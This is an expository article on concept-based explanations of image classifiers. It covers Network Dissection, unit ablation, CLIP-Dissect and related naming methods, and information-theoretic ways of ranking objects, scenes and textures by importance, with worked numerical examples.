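# Concept-based explanation of image classifiers: ranking objects, scenes and textures by their importance

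## What a concept explanation says and what its ranking can mean

A concept-based explanation describes what an image classifier relies on in terms that people recognise, such as "bed", "grass" or "striped", and ranks those terms by their importance for a class. Such explanations are useful partly because a classifier can give right answers for bad reasons. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that has to recognise cars. The car's body is a reliable cue in any setting, whereas a highway in the background only tends to accompany cars. Yet nothing in ordinary training stops the model from using the highway alone, and its accuracy will look fine as long as the test photographs also show highways.

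### What a classifier computes, and what a heat map leaves out

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. The classes may be mostly objects and animals, like the 1,000 in the common version of the ImageNet collection, or kinds of place, like the 365 in Places365. Most such classifiers are neural networks, which are made of layers. The first layer takes in the pixels as numbers, and each later layer computes new numbers from the ones before it. The numbers at a given layer are called its activations. The network finally computes one score per class, called a logit, and predicts the class with the highest logit. To get probabilities, it raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum. Nobody assigns a meaning to the activations in the middle layers. They are a by-product of training, which adjusts the network to make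 its predictions match the labels on the training images.

Heat maps, or saliency maps, are an older and very common kind of explanation. They colour the parts of a picture that most affected the prediction. Many are computed from how much the logit would change if a pixel changed slightly, which gives a location and little else. In *CRAFT*, Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) describe this limit as the difference between where a model looks and what it sees there. Their example is a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon that a network classified as "shovel". A heat map marks a region of the picture but doesn't explain the mistake. Their concept method picked out "dirt" and "ski pants", which begins to explain it, since photographs of shovels often include dirt, or people in ski pants clearing snow.

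Heat maps for different classes can also look nearly the same. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) shows two such maps for one picture of a dog, one of the evidence for "Siberian husky" and one of the evidence for "transverse flute". *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) notes that maps for birds usually highlight the head or upper body whatever the species, so a reader can only guess whether the classification depended on a colour, a texture or the shape of a body part.

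Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, tested what people can learn from such maps. They trained networks on photographs with captions printed on them, worked out whether each network relied more on the photograph or the caption, and asked 50 people to judge this from heat maps. The participants were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing.

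A heat map is also a local explanation, which means it explains the classifier's output for one image. Someone who wants to know whether ears matter for "cat" in general has to look through many maps and form an impression. A global explanation describes how the classifier treats a whole class, and concept methods mostly aim to provide one. The review *Concept Embedding Analysis* (2022) treats this as a difference in kind, because a link between a concept and the network's internal features holds across images from the start.

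### Concepts, vocabularies and probe datasets

In this literature, a concept is a property of images that people can recognise and either name or show by examples. In *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) acknowledge that a concept is hard to define precisely and instead list properties it should have. It should mean something on its own, as a patch of texture does but a single pixel does not. Its examples should resemble one another and differ from examples of other concepts. They add that it should be important for the class. Unlike the other two, this property concerns the classifier as well as the people looking at the images.

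Broden, a dataset of labelled images, covers the usual kinds of concept. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) assembled it from several older datasets. It has labels for 468 scenes, 584 objects, 234 parts of objects, 32 materials, 47 textures and 11 colours. People marked the exact pixels that most of these concepts cover, but scene and texture labels apply to the whole image.

A list like this is a concept vocabulary, and it limits what the explanation can contain. If a network has come to respond to something that Broden has no label for, a method that uses Broden will miss it or give it the nearest available label. Kim and colleagues let the analyst define a concept with pictures instead. To test for stripes, the analyst collects photographs of striped things and a contrasting set of random photographs. In some of their tests, 30 pictures from a search engine were enough.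 Newer work also uses free phrases. *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* (2026) studies a model that matches images to text, and lists "a video game console", "gambling" and "a slot on the top for coins" among the top concepts for the class "amusement arcade". Free phrases make the vocabulary far wider, but they also introduce near-duplicates. The same list contains both "game" and "a game", so one idea can take up several places in a ranking.

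A concept explanation also needs a probe dataset, a set of images on which to run the trained classifier. These images are typically not the classifier's training data, because few training sets have concept labels. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) remark in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* that the choice of probe dataset has depended almost entirely on the availability of such labels. An explanation therefore depends on the classifier, the vocabulary and the probe dataset, and using a different probe dataset can change it considerably.

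### A worked example

Ramaswamy and colleagues used a formula for the scene "golf course" to introduce concept explanations to study participants, most of whom knew little about machine learning.

The formula starts from a constant of 3.71. Grass in the photograph adds 2.61, sky 1.85 and a person 1.03, while a building subtracts 1.94, a wall 1.75 and a road 0.87.

An absent concept adds nothing to the score. A photograph with grass and sky, and none of the other four concepts, scores 2.61 + 1.85 + 3.71 = 8.17. A second photograph has a building, sky, a person and a road, but no grass or wall. It scores −1.94 + 1.85 + 1.03 − 0.87 + 3.71 = 3.78. A similar formula for "street" gives the second photograph 5.83, which is higher than 3.78, so the explanation predicts that the classifier will answer "street".

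The coefficients give the ranking. By absolute size, the order is grass, building, sky, wall, person, road. Buildings, walls and roads have negative coefficients, so they count against "golf course". The constant is larger than any coefficient, so a photograph containing none of the six concepts still scores 3.71, which is meaningful only in comparison with the scores of other classes. For the same reason, a concept with a large coefficient may have little effect on which class is chosen. If sky adds about as much to "street" as to "golf course", it cannot help to choose between them. The formula counts only whether a concept is present, so a strip of lawn behind a car park adds as much to the score as a fairway.

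To produce the coefficients in explanations of this form, Ramaswamy and colleagues ran a scene classifier on the probe images and recorded its predictions. They then fitted a logistic regression, a standard statistical model that adds up weighted inputs to predict a category, to reproduce those predictions from the concept labels that people had given the images. A penalty on the size of the coefficients pushed many of them to zero, which kept the formula short. The regression used only the classifier's predictions and the human labels, not the classifier's activations.

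This matters when a ranking contains a surprise. In another of their examples, a formula with 37 concepts for the class "bedroom", the largest coefficient is +4.2 for bed, as expected, and the next largest positive one is +1.3 for sky. The formula can't show whether the classifier responds to sky seen through a window or the regression only picked up that bedrooms in the probe images show more sky than the other rooms.

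### Three meanings of "important"

A concept can be "important" in at least three senses. It may be *informative about the true label*, meaning that knowing the concept is in the picture changes the odds that the picture belongs to the class. It may be *informative about the classifier's output*, meaning that knowing the concept is there changes the odds that the classifier will name the class. Or the classifier may *use* the concept, meaning that its output would change if the concept changed and everything else in the picture stayed the same. The first two senses describe associations, and mutual information is one measure of them. The third describes cause and effect within a particular classifier.

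In an invented set of 1,000 animal photographs, 100 show zebras. All the zebras have stripes, and no other animal in the set does. Ninety of the zebras are on savannah and 10 are in zoos, while 10 of the other 900 animals are also on savannah. Classifier A labels a photograph "zebra" whenever it contains stripes, whatever the background, and classifier B does so whenever it contains savannah, whatever the animal. A is right on every photograph. B is wrong on the 10 zebras in zoos and the 10 other animals on savannah, so it is right on 98% of the photographs.

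| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers "zebra", all photographs | 10% | 10% |
| Answers "zebra", photographs with stripes | 100% | 90% |
| Answers "zebra", photographs with savannah | 90% | 100% |
| Answer changes if someone paints out the stripes | yes | no |
| Answer changes if someone replaces the savannah | no | yes |

Savannah is highly informative about the true label, since 90 of the 100 savannah photographs show zebras. It is just as informative about the output of A, which doesn't use it. B uses savannah and ignores stripes, yet stripes are strongly associated with its output. For both classifiers, the concept used has a slightly stronger association with the output than the concept ignored, but the whole difference comes from 20 photographs. Without these photographs, A and B give the same output for every picture, so no calculation from outputs and concept labels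 can distinguish them. Distinguishing them would require altering the pictures or looking inside the networks.

Classifier B is plausible. *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) describes a classifier for huskies and wolves that predicted "wolf" when there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

A classifier can also use a concept that is not associated with its answer. Suppose a third classifier answers "zebra" only for striped animals on grass and plain animals on sand, and that each kind of animal appears equally often on either ground. Stripes then affect every answer, yet knowing only that an animal is striped leaves the probability of "zebra" at one half. *Null importance* (2026) gives such interactions, along with redundancy and confounding, as reasons why methods of measuring importance disagree. Confounding makes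 one concept appear to matter because it occurs together with another that does, as with savannah for A. The paper argues that two methods that disagree may be measuring different things, so neither is necessarily wrong.

Work on machine learning in general, mostly on tabular data, makes similar distinctions under other names. *Marginal Contribution Feature Importance* (2020) distinguishes a scientist, who wants to know which genes are relevant to a disease, from an engineer, who wants to know which genes a given model uses. If two genes carry the same information, the scientist should rank them equally, but the engineer should not if the model uses only one. *Exact Shapley Values for Local and Model-True Explanations of Decision Tree Ensembles* (2021) distinguishes "data-true" from "model-true" explanations. *Shapley Marginal Surplus for Strong Models* (2024) reserves "attributive" for importance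 that concerns only the model, where a positive weight implies only that the feature is useful to that model.

These pairs contrast the world with the model, and they tend to leave the case in between unnamed. In Rudin's example of this case, a model predicts re-arrest from age and criminal history and does not use race. Because race is correlated with both in the data, a second model that does use race could reproduce the first one's predictions fairly accurately, and someone might wrongly conclude that the first model predicts arrest because a person is black. Rudin prefers to call such second models "summaries of predictions" rather than explanations, and the golf-course formula is a summary in this sense.

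A network can "use" a concept in more than one sense. Ghorbani and colleagues call a concept important if its presence is necessary for a correct prediction, but one of their experiments tests sufficiency instead. They pasted pieces of a class's four top concepts at random onto a blank image. For 20 of the 100 classes they studied, including zebra, the network classified more than 80% of these collages correctly. Patches of zebra skin can therefore be enough without a zebra's outline, which is good evidence that this network uses them, but doesn't show that they are necessary. A classifier for which either stripes or savannah was enough would also pass the collage test, and it would still classify a savannah photograph as "zebra" after someone had painted out the stripes.

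### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation is faithful to the extent that it matches what the classifier computes, and plausible to the extent that it matches what people expect. The husky and wolf classifier relies on snow, so a ranking that put snow first would be faithful but rather implausible. It would also be the most useful thing to know about that classifier. A ranking that put the shape of the muzzle first would be plausible but unfaithful.

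A reader looking at a ranking can judge only how plausible it is. Fel and colleagues warn of confirmation bias, because concepts that make sense to people need not be the ones a model uses. In Kim and colleagues' caption experiment, people who misread the heat maps were about as likely to be very confident as people who read them correctly.

An odd ranking doesn't prove an error either. When Ghorbani and colleagues ranked concepts for ImageNet's "basketball" class, the players' jerseys placed above the ball. They found a jersey in 48 of the 50 training images they checked, so the network could have learned the association, and it did classify collages of jersey pieces as "basketball". So far, no such independent evidence supports the +1.3 for sky in a bedroom, which could describe the classifier or only the photographs used to explain it.

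Researchers have based concept rankings on four kinds of evidence: single units of a network that respond to labelled concepts, statistical association between concepts and predictions, the sensitivity of a logit to small changes in the network's activations (TCAV, from Kim and colleagues), and the decomposition of activations into recurring parts. They have tested the rankings by comparing them with common sense and expert knowledge, using classifiers built so that the right answer is known, repeating the analysis with other images, examples and layers, and running studies with people.

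## Network units that respond to labelled objects, scenes and textures

The most direct sign that a classifier has learned a concept is a single unit that becomes active on pictures of it. Most classifiers that researchers have examined this way are convolutional networks. Each layer of such a network contains dozens to thousands of units, also called filters, channels or neurons, and each unit applies one small pattern of weights at every position of the image. The output is a coarse grid of numbers, the activation map, with high values wherever something in the image fits the pattern. To find out what a unit responds to, researchers need photographs labelled with the position of each thing in them.

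### The labels in Broden

The Broden dataset supplies labelled photographs. Bau and colleagues took its scenes from ADE20K, objects from ADE20K and Pascal-Context, parts from ADE20K and Pascal-Part, materials from OpenSurfaces, and textures from the Describable Textures Dataset. A program labelled the colours by giving every pixel a common colour name.

The team merged synonyms, ignored distinctions of position such as "left" and "top", and dropped labels with fewer than 10 images, which left 1,197 concepts. (The totals for the six kinds of concept add up to more, presumably because some words count under two kinds.) A pixel can have several labels, so a black pixel on a cat's leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black". The number of images per concept varies widely, averaging 1,703 for materials, 491 for objects and 38 for scenes.

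### How Network Dissection labels a unit

Network Dissection treats each unit as if its job were to mark the pixels of some concept, and then measures how well it does that job for every concept in Broden. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the classifier on every Broden image and collect the unit's activation maps.
2. Find the activation level that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in all images.
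3. Scale each map up to the size of the labelled image, filling in values between the grid points, and keep the region above that level.
4. For each concept, count the pixels that lie in both the unit's region and the concept's labelled region, add them up over the images, and divide by the number of pixels that lie in either.

The last step gives the intersection over union, or IoU, which runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical regions. The unit takes the name of the concept with the highest IoU, if that IoU is above 0.04.

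In a hypothetical set of images with one million pixels, a unit's region covers 5,000 pixels, or 0.5%. Lamps cover 4,000 pixels, and the two overlap on 1,500 pixels. The union is 5,000 + 4,000 − 1,500 = 7,500 pixels, so the IoU is 1,500 / 7,500 = 0.20. The unit easily counts as a lamp detector, although 70% of the pixels in its region are not on lamps.

With the same two regions, a value of 0.04 requires an overlap of only 347 pixels. That is about 7% of the unit's region, and about 17 times the 20 pixels expected by chance. The label "lamp detector" therefore means that the unit responds disproportionately to lamps, though it may also respond to other things.

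The rule also works against large things. If sky covered 200,000 of the million pixels, a unit whose whole 5,000-pixel region lay on sky would have an IoU of only 5,000 / 200,000 = 0.025 and would get no label. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) tried other activation levels in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, a longer account of the method. With looser levels, more units matched colours, textures and large regions. At the strict level, one unit matched paintings and another matched horses, but at a loose level the best match for both was the colour brown. They chose the strict level to bring out specific concepts, so a unit's label depends partly on that choice.

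People agreed with many of the automatic names. Bau and colleagues showed raters 15 images per unit, with the unit's most active regions highlighted, and asked whether a phrase described most of them. The network was AlexNet, an early design with five convolutional layers, trained to recognise 205 kinds of place. In its fifth layer, raters had confirmed a human description for 194 of the 256 units. For these units, raters accepted 71% of the automatic names, compared with 91% of the human descriptions. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%.

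### Which concepts appear, and where

Zhou and colleagues broke down the units with confirmed descriptions by kind of concept:

| Kind of concept | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 36 | 45 | 44 | 19 | 12 |
| Texture | 19 | 53 | 64 | 72 | 23 |
| Material | 0 | 2 | 2 | 9 | 8 |
| Part | 0 | 0 | 13 | 17 | 16 |
| Object | 2 | 22 | 109 | 127 | 114 |
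| Scene | 0 | 4 | 15 | 14 | 21 |
| Units with a confirmed description | 57 of 96 | 126 of 256 | 247 of 384 | 258 of 384 | 194 of 256 |

Nearly all the units that people could describe in the first layer respond to colours or textures, and more than half of those in the fifth layer respond to objects. The table counts units that people could describe, which is a different criterion from having an IoU above 0.04.

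*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) examined VGG-16, a deeper network trained on Places365. The 512 units of its last convolutional layer matched 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. Units two layers earlier matched fewer kinds of object (28) but slightly more parts (25). This version of the method kept the top 1% of activations instead of the top 0.5%, and used a segmentation model instead of people to mark where each concept appears in an image. The segmentation model makes many mistakes (its average IoU on objects was 23.4%), and these affect the names given to units.

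This network was trained on Places365 scene labels, such as "airfield", "hangar" and "runway", and had no labels for objects. One of its units still matched aeroplanes with an IoU of 0.09. A simple cut-off on that unit's activation also distinguished airliners and warplanes from the other ImageNet classes with 85.6% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. The network had never seen the ImageNet photographs, so the match is unlikely to be an accident of one set of pictures.

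The training task affects which concepts a network's units detect. Zhou and colleagues found detectors for more distinct concepts in networks trained on places than in networks trained on ImageNet, where most images show a single object, perhaps because recognising a kitchen or a street requires recognising several things in it. Networks that learned without human labels, for instance by putting shuffled pieces of a picture back in order, had many texture detectors and few object detectors. A network trained to add colour to grey photographs had almost no colour detectors, because its input had no colour.

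Units also changed when the researchers retrained a network for another task. After an AlexNet trained on ImageNet had learned to recognise places, 139 of the 256 units in its fifth layer still matched the same concept as before. One of the others switched from detecting white dogs to detecting waterfalls. Two more switched from dogs to horses and cows, which are common in scenes such as pastures. This suggests that units come to match what is useful for the task, though it doesn't establish that any particular prediction depends on them.

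### Single units compared with mixtures of units

Bau and colleagues used the 256 units in AlexNet's fifth layer to test whether almost any combination of activations would respond to something people can name. They cite an earlier study that had found no difference in this respect between single units and random mixtures of units.

At each position in the image, the activations of the layer's 256 units define a point in a space with one axis per unit. Randomly rotating this space replaces each unit with a weighted mixture of all 256, but loses no information because the rotation can be reversed. The mixtures matched 80% fewer concepts than the original units, and partial rotations gave smaller drops. This suggests that nameable concepts do not lie in every direction, because if they did, the mixtures should have matched about as many concepts as the units.

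The units therefore do have a special relation to nameable concepts, but classification doesn't need it. Zhou and colleagues took an AlexNet with an accuracy of 50.3% on Places365, froze its lower layers and retrained the upper ones. Retraining with the original activations gave an accuracy of 51.9%, and retraining with rotated activations gave 51.7%. Batch normalisation, a common technique for speeding up training, also removed many detectors, yet the network with it was slightly more accurate than the one without (50.5% against 50.0%). So a network in which no unit matches "grass" may still rely on grass, because the information may be spread over many units.

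In *Net2Vec*, Fong and Vedaldi (2018) measured how concepts are spread across units. They took an AlexNet trained on ImageNet and, for each Broden concept, learned weights for combining all the units in a layer, either to mark the concept's pixels or to tell whether the concept was in the image. They then compared each combination with the best single unit on images they had not used to learn the weights.

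In the fifth layer, the weighted combination of units did at least as well as the best single unit for 75.7% of concepts when marking pixels and for 88.1% when detecting whether the concept was present. Many of the exceptions were concepts with very few example images, for which the learned weights fitted the examples too closely. For some colours, the combination did up to four times as well as the best single unit. When detecting whether a concept was present, using more than about 50 of the layer's 256 units didn't help for most kinds of concept, and scenes needed only about 15.

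Fong and Vedaldi also found that one unit often serves several concepts. About 15% of first-layer units were the best single unit for at least 20 concepts in the pixel task. Some of this sharing is unavoidable because Broden has many more concepts than the first layer has units. A clearer example is a fifth-layer unit that responds to sheep, horses and cows, apparently to the torso of a grazing animal. Naming it after any one of the three would be misleading.

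Papers tend to illustrate a unit with the few images that activate it most. These images tend to look alike, and they hide how often the unit misses its concept. When Fong and Vedaldi looked at all the images containing a dog or a train, the region marked by the best unit for that concept missed it entirely in many of them, often because the unit's activation never reached the required level.

These results are compatible with the rotation experiment. A trained unit matches concepts better than a random mixture of units does, but a mixture chosen for one concept usually matches that concept even better. Such a mixture is a direction in the space of activations, and a concept activation vector (CAV) also represents a concept as a direction. More recent work often treats units and directions alike. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) defines a unit as any single number that depends on the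 input image. This includes weighted combinations of neurons and the features of sparse autoencoders, which are additional networks that split a layer's activations into separate parts.

### Whether a prediction depends on a unit

A unit's name describes what activates it, but ranking concepts by importance also requires knowing how the unit's activity affects the prediction. Zhou and colleagues measured this effect by training a linear classifier on the activations of a network's last convolutional layer. The classifier's score for a class is the sum of each unit's activation multiplied by a learned weight, so these products rank the units for a given photograph. For a picture classified as "gardening", the units with the largest products were named "person", "arm", "plate" and "potted plant". For a gardening picture misclassified as cutting vegetables, one of the top units had responded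 to the ground as if it were a table.

The terms in such a ranking add up exactly to the score, but their names are approximate, for the reasons the lamp example illustrates. "Plate" is an odd label for a garden, and the ranking alone doesn't show whether the classifier detected plates there or the unit also responds to something else.

In their 2020 study, Bau and colleagues also switched off units in VGG-16's last convolutional layer by forcing their output to zero, without changing or retraining the rest of the network. For each kind of place, they measured how accurately the network could still tell that place from all the others, on a test where guessing gives 50%. They ranked the units by how much accuracy fell on the training images when each one was switched off, then switched off groups of units and measured the drop on other images.

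The four units that most reduced "ski resort" accuracy when switched off were labelled "snow", "mountain", "house" and "tree". Switching off these four of the layer's 512 units reduced accuracy on the class from 81.4% to 64.0%. Switching off the top 20 reduced it to 53.5%, close to guessing, but only lowered the network's accuracy over all 365 classes from 53.3% to 52.6%. With the other 492 units switched off, ski-resort accuracy was still 77.7%. Across all classes, switching off each class's own top 20 units reduced average single-class accuracy to 53.0%.

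This is causal evidence that the classifier uses these units, but weaker evidence that it uses snow. The researchers chose the units by how much accuracy fell when they were switched off, and looked up their labels afterwards. Switching off a "snow" unit also removes its response to everything else that activates it. If the unit also responds to white clouds, for example, some of the lost accuracy may come from losing its response to clouds.

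The same paper includes an experiment in the opposite order, on a network that generates pictures of churches. The researchers first chose the 20 units that best matched "tree" and then switched them off. The area of trees in the pictures shrank by 53.3% while the buildings stayed, so the effect matched the units' name. A similar test for the classifier would switch off all the units named "snow" and then measure how much worse it recognizes ski resorts.

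Other removal studies seem to disagree. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) describes an earlier finding that removing units selective for one class harms overall accuracy no more than removing other units. *Understanding the Importance of Single Directions via Representative Substitution* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2019) likewise concludes that interpretable units are not critical to a network's performance on new images. Part of the disagreement probably comes from what each study measured. In the ski-resort result, 20 units were essential to one class but had almost no effect on average accuracy across all 365 classes.

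### Naming units in free text

Adding concepts to Broden means labelling more pixels. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) avoids this by using CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions. CLIP turns pictures and phrases into lists of numbers, and a picture and a phrase that belong together get similar lists.

CLIP-Dissect first uses CLIP to score how well every word in a list fits every probe image. The list can be as long as the 20,000 most common English words, and the images need no labels. It then records the unit's average activation on each image. Finally, it looks for the word that best fits the images that activate the unit most. In its basic form, the score of a word *t* for a unit whose most activating images are *B* is

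log p(*t* | *B*) − λ log p(*t*).

The first term is high if CLIP scores the word as a good match for these images. The second term, weighted by λ, lowers the score of words that fit the top images of many units in the layer. The paper's preferred version gives each image a probability of belonging to *B*.

The choice of score greatly affects how often units are named correctly. Oikarinen and Weng compared scores on the final layer of ResNet-50, a network trained on ImageNet, where each unit stands for one class, so the correct name is known. With the 1,000 class names as candidates, their preferred score gave the correct name for 95.0% of units, while a plain comparison between the pattern of activations and CLIP's scores did so for 15.9%.

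Final-layer units are easy to describe because training makes each one respond to exactly one class. The authors judged the description a good match for 65.5% of 500 randomly chosen units. They add that a single word can't describe some units, which may do different things at different activation levels. Averaging the activation map also discards the positions that Network Dissection used, which makes small local patterns harder to name.

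The names CLIP-Dissect gives to units come partly from CLIP's associations, so it can name a unit after something that appears in none of the probe images. With a probe dataset that had no dogs in it, CLIP-Dissect still named the right breed for 46 of 118 dog-breed units. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes that CLIP-Dissect also favours abstract words, such as "fostering" and "bibliographic", which hardly describe anything visible.

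Several later methods try to give units better names. Describe-and-Dissect uses one model to caption the image regions that activate a unit and a language model to summarise the captions. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) concerns names that combine several concepts and are not limited to a fixed list.

Confounding objects in a unit's top images can lead to the wrong name. In *Contrastive Semantic Projection*, Bouanani, Berend and colleagues (2026) give the example of a unit that responds to cartons but is named "cat" because cats often sit in the cartons in its top images. For each top image, their method finds a very similar image that activates the unit less than average, such as a cat without a carton, and subtracts what the two have in common before choosing a name. They report more specific and more accurate names, although the subtraction can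 also remove part of the right concept when it resembles the wrong one. They note that FALCON, an earlier contrastive method, classified only about 20% of units as explainable.

The other weakness is that the right name may not be on the list. In *LINE*, Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026) have a language model propose a name and an image generator draw five pictures of it. They measure how strongly the pictures activate the unit and give the result to the language model, which then proposes another name. They repeat this ten times. One unit first labelled "pool table" responded more strongly to weightlifting. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) also checks whether the proposed concept activates the unit.

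Zaigrajew and colleagues scored names by the probability that a picture generated from the name activates the unit more than a control picture does, where 0.5 is chance. On ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, LINE scored 0.97 and CLIP-Dissect 0.87. On a vision transformer, they scored 0.94 and 0.74. This test may favour LINE, which chooses names by their effect on generated pictures. The researchers also measured how closely a unit's activation on each image correlated with how well the name fit that image. On ResNet-50, the correlation averaged only about 0.08 for LINE and 0.03 for CLIP-Dissect. A unit can therefore respond more strongly to weightlifting than to almost anything else, even though weightlifting explains very little of its activity.

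Oikarinen and Weng looked at the link between units and classes as well as the link between concepts and units. In ResNet-50, each class's logit depends on a weighted sum of 2,048 unit activations, so sorting the weights would rank the named units for that class. For some classes, the units with the largest weights already seemed to detect the class itself, and a ranking that puts a "zebra" unit first for the class "zebra" explains little. A weight's size correlated only weakly with the similarity in meaning between the names of the unit and class it connects. The correlation was 0.12 over all two million weights and 0.26 among the 50,000 largest, so a unit's name is a poor guide to how much a given class depends on it.

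## Rankings from statistical association between concepts and predictions

Concepts can be ranked without examining a classifier's units. The calculation needs only a set of images, a record of the concepts in each image, and the class predicted for each image. Concepts strongly associated with the predicted class rank high. This works for any classifier, even if only its predictions are available. Because the ranking measures association, it can't show on its own which concepts the classifier uses.

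### Measuring information in bits

The entropy of a variable *Y* measures how uncertain its value is:

H(*Y*) = −Σ p(*y*) log₂ p(*y*),

where the sum runs over the possible values *y*. In a set with equal numbers of bedrooms and other rooms, the kind of room has an entropy of 1 bit, like the toss of a coin. If 90% of the rooms were bedrooms, the entropy would be only 0.47 bits, because "bedroom" would usually be a correct guess.

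The mutual information of a concept *C* and *Y* is the entropy that knowing *C* removes, on average:

I(*C*; *Y*) = H(*Y*) − H(*Y* | *C*).

Suppose that beds appear in 90% of the bedrooms and 10% of the other rooms. Bedrooms then make up 90% of the photographs with a bed and 10% of those without one, which leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty in either case. The mutual information is therefore 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. Walls appear in even more of the bedrooms, 95%, but they also appear in 90% of the other rooms, so they hardly distinguish bedrooms from other rooms and their mutual information is only about 0.007 bits.

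Now suppose that pillows appear in 95% of the photographs with a bed and 5% of those without, whatever the kind of room. Pillows are then in 86% of bedrooms and 14% of other rooms, which gives 0.42 bits and puts "pillow" just behind "bed". Yet anyone who already knows whether there is a bed learns nothing more about the room from the pillow. Conditional mutual information captures this. It is the entropy that *C* removes when another concept *D* is already known:

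I(*C*; *Y* | *D*) = H(*Y* | *D*) − H(*Y* | *C*, *D*).

| Concept | Information on its own | Information once "bed" is known |
|---|---|---|
| Bed | 0.531 bits | – |
| Pillow | 0.416 bits | 0 bits |
| Wall | 0.0066 bits | 0.0024 bits |

(The last figure assumes that, within each kind of room, walls are equally common with and without a bed.) Once "bed" is known, "wall" ranks above "pillow". The score for "bed" also depends on the order. If "pillow" comes first, it gets 0.42 bits and "bed" adds only 0.12. The total is 0.53 bits in either order, so the data alone don't determine how to split it between the two concepts. Shapley values split it by averaging each concept's contribution over all possible orders.

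Conditioning on one concept can also make another more informative. Consider the classifier described earlier, which predicts "zebra" for striped animals on grass and plain animals on sand. Stripes and ground each provide 0 bits about the prediction on their own, so a ranking of single concepts would put both at the bottom. Once the ground is known, stripes provide the full 1 bit.

Mutual information doesn't distinguish positive from negative associations, so a concept can rank high for a class because it is nearly always absent from that class. Mutual information also depends on how common the class is. If only 1% of the rooms were bedrooms, the value for "bed" would fall from 0.53 bits to 0.025, even though beds would be just as common in each kind of room.

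### The true label and the classifier's output

The figures in the table describe rooms, so they would be the same for any classifier. They would describe a classifier only if *Y* were its output.

Suppose a classifier detects beds perfectly and answers "bedroom" exactly when it detects one. "Bed" then provides 1 bit of information about its output, and "pillow" provides 0.71 bits. The classifier ignores pillows, but the figure for "pillow" is higher than the 0.42 bits for the true labels because the classifier's answers follow beds more closely than the true labels do. For a classifier that uses only pillows, the two figures are swapped.

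Conditioning on the other concept gives the right answer here. For the first classifier, "pillow" adds no information once "bed" is known, while "bed" adds 0.29 bits once "pillow" is known. This result depends on the few photographs that show one without the other, and on having both concepts in the vocabulary. If "bed" were missing, "pillow" would rank first with 0.71 bits, and nothing in the ranking would reveal the error.

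### Avoiding near-duplicates

In *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) rank concepts by relevance minus redundancy. The first concept is the one with the highest mutual information with the class. Each later one has the highest value of

I(*C*; *Y*) − the average of I(*C*; *C′*) over the concepts *C′* already chosen.

Their example is the robin. "Red breast" and "red chest" are both relevant but nearly identical, so after choosing "red breast" the method next selects something like the shape of the beak. In the bedroom example, after "bed", "pillow" scores 0.42 − 0.71 = −0.30 and "wall" scores 0.0024, so "wall" comes second. The negative score shows that the formula is an approximation, since knowing about pillows can't increase the average uncertainty. The formula subtracts everything that two concepts have in common, even what is unrelated to the class.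 It also compares concepts only in pairs, so it misses combinations like stripes and ground.

Here *Y* is the true label. The method fixes the ranking before training, so it describes the dataset, and training then fits a classifier to the ranking. Several linear classifiers train together, one each on the first 8 concepts, the first 16, the first 32 and so on, which pushes the most useful information towards the top of the list.

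The ranking is meant to let a person correct the classifier by checking its concept scores from the top and stopping early. Chen and colleagues prove that the expected number of checks can grow as slowly as the logarithm of the vocabulary size if the chance of having to go deeper falls fast enough from one level to the next. On a dataset of birds, they estimate that this chance falls by a factor of 0.9636 per level. By their theorem, that is fast enough only if each level has at most about 4% more concepts than the one before. If the levels doubled in size, as in 8, 16 and 32 concepts, the expected number of checks would grow almost in proportion to the vocabulary.

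Jeyakumar, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Automatic Concept Extraction for Concept Bottleneck-based Video Classification*, instead repeatedly add the concept that most increases the set's information about the label. They stop when the set provides a chosen fraction of the information that the full vocabulary would. They state that this always yields at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, of the information in the best set of the same size. That guarantee requires diminishing returns, meaning that a concept never adds more information later than it would have added earlier. It doesn't hold in general, because stripes add no information at first but add one bit once the ground is known.

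### Asking for the next most informative concept

Information pursuit orders concepts separately for each image, because a concept's usefulness depends on what is already known about the image. For example, asking about pillows is of little use once a photograph is known to show a beach. The method treats concepts as questions, such as whether a bird has a hooked beak. It starts with the question that has the highest mutual information with the class, then at each step picks the one with the highest conditional mutual information given the answers so far.

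Learning that a photograph shows a bed raises the probability of "bedroom" from 50% to 90%. Learning whether it also shows pillows would leave the probability at 90% either way. Learning that it shows a wall would raise the probability to 90.5%, and learning that it doesn't would lower it to 82%, so "wall" is the better second question, though not a very good one.

In its original form, the method needs a model of how all the answers and labels vary together. Chattopadhyay, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Variational Information Pursuit for Interpretable Predictions*, say that classifying handwritten digits this way, with small patches of pixels as the questions, would take weeks. They instead train one network to pick the next question, given the answers so far, and another to predict the class from the answers. They train both networks to bring the prediction after each new answer close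 to the class probabilities given the whole image. They prove that a perfect solution to this training problem would always pick the most informative question. Real networks only approximate that solution, but the method was 10 to 100 times faster than the original, with competitive accuracy.

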